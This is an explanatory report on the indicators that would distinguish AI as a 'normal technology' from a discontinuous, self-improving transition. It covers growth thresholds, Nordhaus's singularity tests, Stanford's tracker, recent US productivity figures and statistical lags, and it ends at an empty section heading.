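# Observable indicators that would show AI departing from normal technology dynamics

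## What is a "normal technology", and what would count as a departure from it?

Researchers disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change society. Some call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to spread as electricity and the internet did, with its large effects taking decades to arrive because people, firms and institutions need that long to adjust. Others expect a discontinuous transition, a change in the pace of AI progress or economic growth that is too large and fast to be a continuation of earlier trends. On most accounts, this transition would begin when AI takes over the work of improving AI. People on both sides want measurable indicators that would show early which future is coming.

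Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also explained that a government would want to know whether AI is a normal technology because precautions that help if it is can do harm if it isn't, and vice versa. For example, limiting the most powerful systems to a few organizations might help contain an AI that escapes human control, but if AI is a normal technology, it would mainly concentrate economic power.

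### A claim about causes

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to matter about as much. Their thesis is about how AI will change society. In a later guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long chain of causes between an improvement in AI's abilities and a change in society. Someone has to build a product around the new ability, users have to learn it, firms have to reorganize their work, and legislators sometimes have to rewrite a law. Most of these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better system does little to remove them.

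The forecast of slow effects therefore does not depend on AI progress stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor told newly persuaded readers that they might have misunderstood it. They wrote that neither a weak model release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against the thesis.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main precedent. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The gains came once they saw that electricity could carry power wherever a machine was needed, so they could lay out the whole building around the production line. They also had to hire and train workers differently. The economic historian Paul David found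 that the benefits did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

A technology is normal or abnormal depending on how fast its impact arrives and by what route, not on how large the impact is. Electricity remade industry and still counts as normal. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) notes that earlier technologies routinely set off investment bubbles, created monopolies, wiped out some occupations, and went through a dangerous early period before regulators caught up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. A crash in AI shares or the collapse of one profession would therefore fit the normal view.

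### Four stages, and the evidence for each

Theories of how technologies spread usually distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into early and late stages, for four stages in all. In slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan assigns each stage its own kind of evidence and its own factors that slow it.

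| Stage | Example from software | Evidence | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities (invention) | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products and applications (innovation) | AI code editors | Uplift studies | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption (diffusion) | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
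| Adaptation (diffusion) | Software made to order for each team or person | Economic indicators | Reorganizing firms, changing laws and norms |

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. It measures methods well, but people often read it as a measure of usefulness. GPT-4, a model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam takers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this is very little evidence of its ability to practice law, since lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Uplift studies come closer to measuring usefulness. Researchers give professionals a working product and measure how much it helps them under realistic conditions.

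The third stage needs its own evidence because people may not use a product even when it is useful. Narayanan gave an example in a 2025 conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. OpenAI had offered "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for about a year. O'Reilly reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. A benchmark would have registered the new models at once, but a survey of only whether people used ChatGPT would have missed how few used these models. A good survey therefore has to measure how often people use AI and for what.

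Adaptation is the slowest stage, and the stage where the large economic gains are supposed to appear. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said that adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. He speculates that firms may one day stop buying standard software and have AI write their own. This would change the role of software companies, and it would require more than a better model.

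The stages also feed back into one another. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more driving, which produced better data, but this took more than two decades because each round put people at risk. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* discusses how far this holds for AI in general. In it, Ajeya Cotra breaks Narayanan's proposed limit into two parts: developers must wait for real-world data to accumulate, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. The wider disagreement between the two sides depends partly on how much AI can learn without leaving the laboratory.

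### The rival picture

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published two weeks before the Princeton essay, takes the opposite view. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, OpenBrain's own models do more and more of its research, and progress accelerates beyond those trends.

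AI 2027 tracks this with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half's worth of research progress in a week. The measure includes the time that experiments take to run, so faster thinking does not raise it proportionally. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier is only 4. It reaches 10 in June and 50 in September. The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to growth in computing power, which continues at its old rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

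Recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one, is behind these numbers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares this to a 3D printer that can print itself a finer print head with no outside technology (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). He thinks AI could reach this point within two years.

Skeptics reply that the loop will run short of computing power. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, gives the scenario's answer that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, as human researchers have been doing for years. Skeptics counter that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips. If they are right, the loop still operates, but over decades, and the result starts to look like normal technology.

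In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which clarifies what they disagree about. It defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. Both camps accept that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, though the *AI 2027* camp thinks it might stop being one somewhat before then. Both also accept that the normal view will have failed if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this, because they think such a system could only come from long contact with the real world.

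*AI 2027* predicts continuous progress that accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research, rather than a sudden jump. Calling the transition "discontinuous" can therefore mislead, because on a chart it would look like a curve growing steeper. The test for any indicator is whether its curve has steepened more than would be expected from the earlier trend.

### Three departures

People often speak of "the" break from normal technology as a single event. It could be any of three, and they need separate measurements.

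AI would depart from normal technology in capability if systems gained abilities much faster than past trends predict. It would depart in the pace of AI research if the progress multiplier stayed well above 1 for long enough to matter. It would depart in its economic or social effects if output, employment or institutions changed faster than they did under earlier general-purpose technologies. *AI 2027* links the three in a sequence in which faster research produces more capable AI, which then transforms the economy. In his AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan denies that each step automatically leads to the next. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as separate dimensions, none of which implies another.

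Research could speed up without a matching gain in capability. Narayanan notes that an AI which "built its own successor" might only have tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked, as software has done for years. He expects that kind of automation to help much more with speed and efficiency, which are easy to check, than with creativity, which is hard to check. *AI 2027* itself contains a second case. Suppose the cost of training a model of GPT-4's quality has been halving every year, and the multiplier on research speed jumps to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, automated researchers would hit them after 18 to 37 days. Progress would stop with training between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper.

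Capability could also jump without research speeding up. A company that suddenly acquired far more computing power could train a much stronger model while its human researchers worked at their usual speed.

The economy can lag behind both. New medical treatments often need trials that last 10 to 15 years, however quickly an AI proposes them. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house at first, so its research speeds up while most of the economy has nothing new to adopt. The economy could also change first. Narayanan believes that today's models already have the potential to transform the economy, and that the barriers will fall over a couple of decades even if the models never improve. On that reasoning, if the barriers fell in three years, there would be an economic departure without any gain in capability, although he gives no reason to expect this.

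Social effects can also come before economic ones. Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labor market but still considers AI's risks abnormal. In a May 2026 reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, they acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. Their case on misuse rests on a separate argument about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks would therefore be weak evidence about economic growth.

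A confirmed departure in research pace would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis without refuting it. They concede in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement, although they do not think this would lead to superintelligence.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator has to be measurable, but the things that are easy to measure tend to be less important. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%. The question has a clear answer, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition is so narrow that the answer reveals little about AI's effects. The question "Has anyone built AGI?" is broader, but they doubt that people would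 be sure of the answer even after it had happened.

An indicator should also be hard to game, because AI companies produce much of the evidence about AI and choose what to publish. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues found further down in the announcement that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody outside the company could check how much the agents had copied from existing systems. The result may well be real, but it is worth little as an indicator until an independent evaluator can repeat it.

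Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator moves before the change it is meant to signal, as building permits rise months before new houses appear. A lagging indicator moves only afterward, like a heating bill that arrives after a cold month. Narayanan suggests that software engineering may be a leading indicator for other office work because coding agents spread there early.

An early signal is no use if both futures would produce it. A discriminating indicator is one whose reading is much more probable under one view than under the other. A sore throat tells a doctor little about whether a patient has a cold or a streptococcal infection, since both cause it. A positive swab for the bacterium is common with the infection and uncommon with a cold, so it discriminates. The same idea has an exact form in probability theory:

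odds after the reading = odds before × (probability of the reading if a discontinuous transition is under way ÷ probability of the reading if AI is a normal technology)

If an observer starts at 50%, a reading that is 1.2 times as probable under a discontinuous transition as under normal technology raises their probability of a discontinuous transition to about 55%. A reading that is ten times as probable raises it to about 91%. Most headlines about AI report the weaker kind of evidence. High benchmark scores are an example, since Kapoor and colleagues all think AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.

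Indicators that respond sooner tend to be worse at distinguishing the two futures. National economic statistics would distinguish them well, but they come at the end of the causal chain, while benchmarks come at the start and change within days of a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to find something in between. They run HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, and in their AI as Normal Technology guide they plan to turn it into an early warning system that reports when agents cross the ability thresholds needed to transform a given field. They regard those thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for a large effect, so an alarm from HAL would not show whether the field was going to change.

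## How fast would productivity and GDP have to grow?

The two views differ most in what they imply for national economic statistics. If AI is a normal technology, US output should keep growing by a few percent a year for decades. In the most extreme version of a discontinuous transition, output would double in less than three years. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several growth rates between these two as signs that AI is departing from normal technology dynamics.

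### What the statistics measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because firms get more out of the same workers and equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) isolates the second cause. It is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Economists separate the two with a formula called growth accounting:

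growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of hours worked + growth of TFP

Here α is capital's share of income, the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software rather than to workers. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives labor productivity:

growth of labor productivity = α × (growth of capital − growth of hours worked) + growth of TFP

If α is 0.4, capital grows 3% a year faster than hours, and TFP grows 1% a year, then labor productivity grows 0.4 × 3% + 1% = 2.2% a year.

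A company that fills a warehouse with AI chips is adding capital, so labor productivity can rise while TFP doesn't. TFP rises only if AI lets firms produce more from the same chips, buildings and people. Because TFP growth is calculated as the output growth that capital and labor don't explain, it also includes any error in measuring capital or hours.

### The proposed thresholds

The lowest threshold is a repeat of the information technology boom of 1995–2005. US labor productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in that decade, about twice as fast as in the two decades before, and GDP grew by about 3.4% a year. A repeat would not show that AI had departed from normal technology dynamics, because the internet drove much of that boom, and Narayanan and Kapoor count the internet as a normal technology.

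The next threshold is growth above any sustained modern rate. China grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. A country at the technological frontier can't do that, and US growth hasn't averaged much above 4.5% in any postwar decade. Sustained growth above 10% would therefore be new for any large economy, and even 6% would be new for the United States.

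The highest threshold is "explosive" growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined a similar tenfold acceleration in growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). The main argument for such growth is that AI would create a feedback loop. Today extra output can buy more machines but not more workers, so each new machine adds less than the last. If AI could do the workers' jobs, extra output could also buy more labor, in the form of chips, and some of that labor would do research that made the rest more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but they still concluded that high confidence in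 explosive growth was unwarranted.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus sets a somewhat lower threshold. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. For comparison, the output of US businesses outside farming has grown by 2.7% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

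| Threshold | Output growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses since late 2019 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| Repeat of the 1995–2005 boom | 3.4% | 21 years |
| Above any sustained modern rate | More than 10% | Less than 7.3 years |
| Nordhaus's singularity | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects an effect too small to reach even the first threshold. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies the share of economic tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. He estimates that within ten years firms will profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks and save about 14% on them. This would raise TFP by about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

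Acemoglu's inputs come from early studies of AI, and much larger ones are easy to imagine. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the same formula would give a gain of 25%, or about 2.3% a year for a decade, though the formula is only an approximation for changes that large. This would exceed the gains from the information technology boom but would be far from explosive, and growth would fall back once firms had made the savings. Explosive growth needs the feedback loop, in which output buys more AI labor and AI labor produces more output. Acemoglu's method leaves this out, so the dispute is mainly about whether AI will be able to replace workers broadly enough for the loop to operate.

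### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus wanted signs that would appear before growth reached 20%. Computing has been getting much cheaper for decades, but production also needs labor, energy and materials. In his account, the effect on growth depends on how easily cheap information can replace them.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing falls by 1% relative to wages. If firms then increase their use of computing relative to labor by more than 1%, the elasticity is above one, and computing takes a growing share of their costs. If they increase it by less than 1%, the elasticity is below one. Computing's share of costs then shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and growth comes to depend on labor, the slowly growing input.

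With an elasticity above one, capital's share of income heads toward 100%, and output becomes proportional to the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. If quality improves at a constant rate *h* and people save a constant fraction *s* of output, then, ignoring depreciation:

growth of output = *h* + *s* × (output ÷ capital)

Output per unit of capital grows at rate *h*, so the second term keeps increasing and growth has no upper limit. In Nordhaus's simulation, labor is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth goes off the chart after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

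Nordhaus derived five tests from this model, added a sixth for errors in the data, and published the final version in 2021. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has since built on his work with a monthly tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, which uses three of his six tests.

| Test | Reasoning | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | Machines can replace workers, so scarce labor no longer limits growth | Ambiguous: close to one | Dropped: timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
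| 2. Rising productivity growth | This is the main prediction of the model | Negative | Kept |
| 3. Rising capital share of income | Income goes to the input that does the work | Positive | Kept |
| 4. Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Cheap information capital accumulates faster than output | Negative | Dropped: the ratio could move either way |
| 5. Rising share of information capital in all capital | The fastest-improving kind of capital takes over | Positive | Kept |
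| 6. Productivity growth missing from official accounts | Poor measurement could hide an acceleration | Negative | Dropped: no regular estimates exist |

The second test is the most important, but Nordhaus warns that it is not very specific, since productivity growth can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. For the sixth test, he looked at industries outside information technology. If their computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, unexplained productivity growth in these industries should have surged, and broadly it did not.

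Stanford's objection to the fourth test follows from Nordhaus's equation. Nordhaus's prediction that the ratio of capital to output will rise applies to capital measured in "efficiency units", which count one chip as two if it is twice as fast. Without that adjustment, each unit of capital eventually produces more and more, so the ratio falls. It might still rise early in a transition, as firms build data centers before those centers add much to output. Either a rise or a fall in the unadjusted ratio would therefore be consistent with a singularity.

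Nordhaus also estimated how far away a singularity was on the two positive tests. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. The share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, which would take it to 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital's share would take more than a century to reach the same mark. These projections assume that the shares will keep rising at the same pace, which is the point in dispute, so they are more useful as a measure of how slowly the old trends were moving than as a forecast.

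### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The lab's Transformation Tracker follows 12 series. Some come from Nordhaus's three surviving tests, and the lab added others, including output growth, interest rates and energy. The tracker's readings for July 1, 2026 were as follows.

| Series | Rating | What the lab observed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break |
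| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Real 10-year interest rate | Mild | Elevated |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Old upward trend continuing |
| Capital share down the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Capital share down the supply chain, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the levels of the early 2000s |
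| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Old upward trend continuing |
| Primary energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

The two supply-chain series measure the share of a product's price that ultimately goes to capital. When someone buys a laptop, part of the price pays the manufacturer's workers and part pays for components, whose makers also have workers and machines, so the lab traces the payments through the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making more machines with no human labor at any stage. Few other statistics come as close to measuring the feedback loop behind explosive growth, and for electronics the share is not rising.

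To produce the ratings, the lab first converts each share *p* to its logit, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), because a share cannot exceed 100% and a straight-line trend eventually would. It then fits a straight line to each series, usually from 1997 to 2019. The model allows for autocorrelated errors, meaning that a year above the line is more likely to be followed by another. Otherwise, a single long economic boom would count as many separate pieces of evidence.

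The lab then runs a bootstrap, a simulation method for estimating how much a series could vary by chance. It generates an artificial history from the fitted model, refits the model to that history and simulates values for the years after 2019. Repeating this many times gives a range of values to expect if nothing unusual is happening. The lab compares a one-year average of the actual data with this range. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th percentile as mild evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

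If nothing had changed and no series had a trend, about 20% of readings, or two to three of the 12, would still reach the 80th percentile by chance. Six actually did, but this is weaker evidence of a change than the count suggests because of how the lab defines "nothing unusual".

### Do the strong ratings show a break?

The lab centers the simulated values on the trend's 2010 level and keeps that center constant instead of extending the trend. A series that was already rising before 2019 and kept rising will therefore be well above the center by 2026. At the rate Nordhaus measured, capital's share would have risen about 7.5 percentage points from 2010 to 2026 even without AI.

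Both strong ratings fit this description. The lab describes the capital share and the share of software and R&D in business assets as continuing their historical upward trends, which Nordhaus had already found in data that ended years before ChatGPT. The lab chose the 2010 baseline deliberately because it wants a long-lasting trend toward capital to count as evidence. That is reasonable if the transformation is slow, like the one Nordhaus modeled. But a continuing trend is not a good test for a break, because it is about as likely if AI is a normal technology as if a discontinuous transition is under way.

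Newer figures for the capital share support the same conclusion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share of nonfarm business output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If the remaining 47% grew at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%. That would be about 2096, close to the 2100 he projected almost ten years ago. Nordhaus notes that such figures include depreciation and some of the income of the self-employed, so not all of the 47% is a return on machines. He also notes that economists do not fully understand why the share has risen.

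The mild rating for information processing equipment is more informative than the strong ratings. The equipment's share of the capital stock was falling when Nordhaus examined it, and it has since recovered. The test uses the 2010 level as a flat baseline, which is harder for a falling series to pass because it must first reverse its decline. But the recovery has only returned the share to its level in the early 2000s, just after the last technology boom, so it is better evidence of a repeat of that boom than of anything larger.

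Small movements can also change a rating. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated interest rates "neutral" in an earlier version, called the Takeoff Tracker. By July it had changed the rating to "mild", although its description of the data was the same word for word. Across all 12 series, the lab finds no decisive evidence of transformation.

### The latest US figures

Labor productivity in nonfarm businesses grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An annualized rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts a full year, so the actual gain over the three months was about 0.9%. Productivity was 2.1% higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

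| Period | Labor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak period, but only to its postwar average. Among recent years, only 2024 has matched the pace of the 1995–2005 boom.

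The recovery also has explanations other than AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Over the past year nonfarm output grew by 2.3% and hours worked by only 0.2%. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics attributes the slow growth in hours to weak hiring and a labor force that is barely growing. High productivity growth is easier to reach when hours are nearly flat, but it doesn't mean output is booming.

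GDP growth looks stronger. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports annualized growth of 4.3%, up from the first estimate of 3.4%. Gross domestic income, which measures the same activity by adding up what people and firms earn, grew 4.4%. Both are well above the postwar average of about 3%. The productivity figure is still based on the first GDP estimate, so the revision due on December 8 will probably raise it.

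AI investment is part of the reason for the jump in US growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, business investment grew at a 12.7% rate and spending on computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Many of the chips are imported, though, and imports are subtracted when calculating GDP. A new data center also adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive, so fast growth from construction is weak evidence that AI is transforming production.

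One quarter is also too short to show a new trend. Growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4.0% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). A running estimate for the last quarter of 2026, cited by Chinn (2026) in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, is back down to 2.9%.

### How many years of data would it take?

Productivity growth swings just as widely. Before the latest revisions, the *Nonfarm Business Sector* series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database showed annualized growth of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% two quarters later. Annual growth varies less, but its standard deviation since 2000 has still been roughly 1.5 percentage points, so about a third of years would normally fall further than that from the average.

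Averaging several years reduces this noise. The standard error of an average, which measures how far it typically strays from the true rate, is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of years. Suppose an observer announces a change only when the new average is so high that chance alone would produce it 5% of the time, which matches the Stanford lab's cutoff for strong evidence. Suppose too that the observer wants an 80% chance of noticing a change that is real. The number of years needed is then:

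years = (2.49 × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)²

The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, which sets the 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84, which sets the 80% chance of detection. For a rise of one percentage point and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula gives (2.49 × 1.5 ÷ 1)², or about 14 years. With a standard deviation of 1 point it would take about 6 years, and with 2 points about 25. For a jump from 2% to 10%, a rise of 8 points, the formula gives about 0.2 years, so the first full year of data would be enough. A reading of 10% would be more than five standard deviations above the old average.

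Even 14 years is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the observer knows the old growth rate exactly. If the old rate is an average over the 12 years from 2007 to 2019, it has a standard error of about 0.43 percentage points. Later data can't reduce that error, which is large enough to keep the chance of detecting a one-point rise below 80% however long the observer waits. Using all the data since 1947 as the baseline gives a wait of about 17 years, but this wrongly assumes that productivity had one steady growth rate over the whole period.

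In the recovery since 2019, productivity growth has averaged 0.7 percentage points more than in the previous business cycle. The standard error of that difference is also about 0.7 points, so chance could easily account for all of it. A repeat of the information technology boom could be under way now, but productivity statistics could not confirm it until the 2030s.

A discontinuous transition could also begin gradually instead of with a jump to 10%. *AI 2027* describes a curve that steepens. If productivity growth started at 2% and rose by one percentage point a year, the same test would take about four years to detect the change, and growth would by then have reached 6%.

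## How late would official statistics show a change?

These waiting times apply only if statisticians record output and hours correctly and without delay. In practice, the first figures come out late, revisions can change them a lot, and some of what AI produces never enters them. These problems could hide a modest change in the national statistics, but not a very large one. People who expect AI to have large effects often cite these problems to explain why the statistics still look ordinary.

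### Publication and revision

The Bureau of Labor Statistics released its first productivity estimate for the third quarter of 2026 on November 5, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A change that began in early July would therefore have taken four months to appear. Industry data take longer to come out. The bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* for 2025 was released on November 20, 2026, almost 11 months after the year ended.

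Later revisions can change what the statistics show. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (Cleveland Fed, 2025) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the United States is in a period of high productivity growth. With the data available in August 2024, the model still indicated low growth. In September, government statisticians revised the national accounts back to 2018, which raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year and estimated wage and consumption growth by more. By November, the model's probability of high growth had risen to 41%, mostly because of revisions to earlier quarters.

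Hours worked are just as hard to measure. Britain's Office for National Statistics adopted a new way of counting them in November 2026. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that British output per hour had grown 3.4% since 2019 under the old method, which relied on a household survey, and 8.8% under the new one.

Even accurate figures need time to show a trend. The 14-year wait for a one-point rise came from a test that used productivity figures alone, which the economists Kahn and Rich also found are not enough. Their model, which the Cleveland Fed uses, adds wages and consumption because both tend to rise with productivity in the long run. It also assumes only two trend rates, estimated at 1.3% and 3.0% a year. With the added data, it would have detected the speedup of 1997 and the slowdown of 2005 within about two years, but it has also given false alarms, mainly around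 recessions. Because it allows only two rates, it can detect a return to 1990s growth but can't identify anything faster.

### The Solow paradox

Computers are the best-known example of a technology whose effect showed up late in the statistics. On July 12, 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a line that Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* quotes in its discussion of AI. The Cleveland Fed dates the productivity boom that followed to 1997, almost a decade after Solow's remark and more than 20 years after the information technology revolution began.

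Most of that delay was the time the boom itself took to arrive, and slow statistics added only about two years. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) shows that a similar model, given only data through 1997, would have left it unclear whether a boom had started. But Kahn and Rich's model would have shown a clear rise in 1998, and by 1999 its results would have been nearly the same as they are with hindsight.

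*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several explanations for why computers did not show up in the productivity statistics. The first is that computers were still a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. A sector that makes up 1% of the economy and grows 30% a year adds only 0.3 percentage points to growth. If this explanation is right, the paradox supports the normal-technology view that diffusion is slow, and gives little reason to think that statistics miss technological revolutions.

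### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics miss part of what firms produce when they reorganize around a new technology. This work has lasting value, but national accounts mostly leave it out of output while counting the hours people spend on it. Measured productivity therefore grows too slowly at first and too fast later, when firms collect the returns on the unrecorded investment.

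Suppose a firm's staff produce $100 of goods an hour. In year 1 the firm moves 10% of its hours from production to building new processes around AI. It keeps this up for three years, then cuts the share to 5% and finally to zero. From year 2 on, the new processes add $4 a year to what an hour of production yields. If an hour spent building processes is worth as much as an hour of production, true productivity equals output per production hour, and:

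measured productivity = (1 − share of hours diverted) × output per production hour

| Year | Hours diverted | True productivity | Measured productivity | True growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $100 | $100.00 | | |
| 1 | 10% | $100 | $90.00 | 0% | −10.0% |
| 2 | 10% | $104 | $93.60 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 10% | $108 | $97.20 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 5% | $112 | $106.40 | 3.7% | 9.5% |
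| 5 | 0% | $116 | $116.00 | 3.6% | 9.0% |

Measured productivity stays below its starting level for three years, then grows more than twice as fast as true productivity because hours are returning to production.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that counting the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software would make US TFP 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figure. This large gap took decades to build up. Even if all of it had opened after Solow's remark, it would have grown by only about half a percentage point a year.

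A much faster change would stay hidden only if firms diverted an implausible share of working hours to reorganization, which people would notice even without GDP data. In the formula, measured growth is lower than true growth only while the diverted share is rising. If true productivity grew 10% a year and measured productivity only 2%, that share would have to reach 7% in the first year, 20% by the third and 31% by the fifth.

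### Output that GDP misses

GDP mostly values goods and services at the price people pay. If someone stops paying a tax adviser $300 and gets the same advice from a free chatbot, the advice drops out of GDP.

Real output figures can also miss improvements in quality, because statisticians calculate them by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose a $20 AI subscription buys a model twice as good as it did last year. If the index treats the two models as the same product, real output looks unchanged. If statisticians adjust for quality, they record the price as having halved and real output as having doubled.

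Both problems mainly affect what consumers get from AI. When a business uses a free or underpriced model to make something it sells, the result still enters GDP through the sale. A constant undercount also wouldn't hide a change in trend, as the Cleveland Fed notes, although a growing one could. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's GDP-B project estimates benefits that GDP leaves out, and the lab plans to use it to add a measure of uncounted productivity to its tracker.

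### Sectors that AI can't speed up

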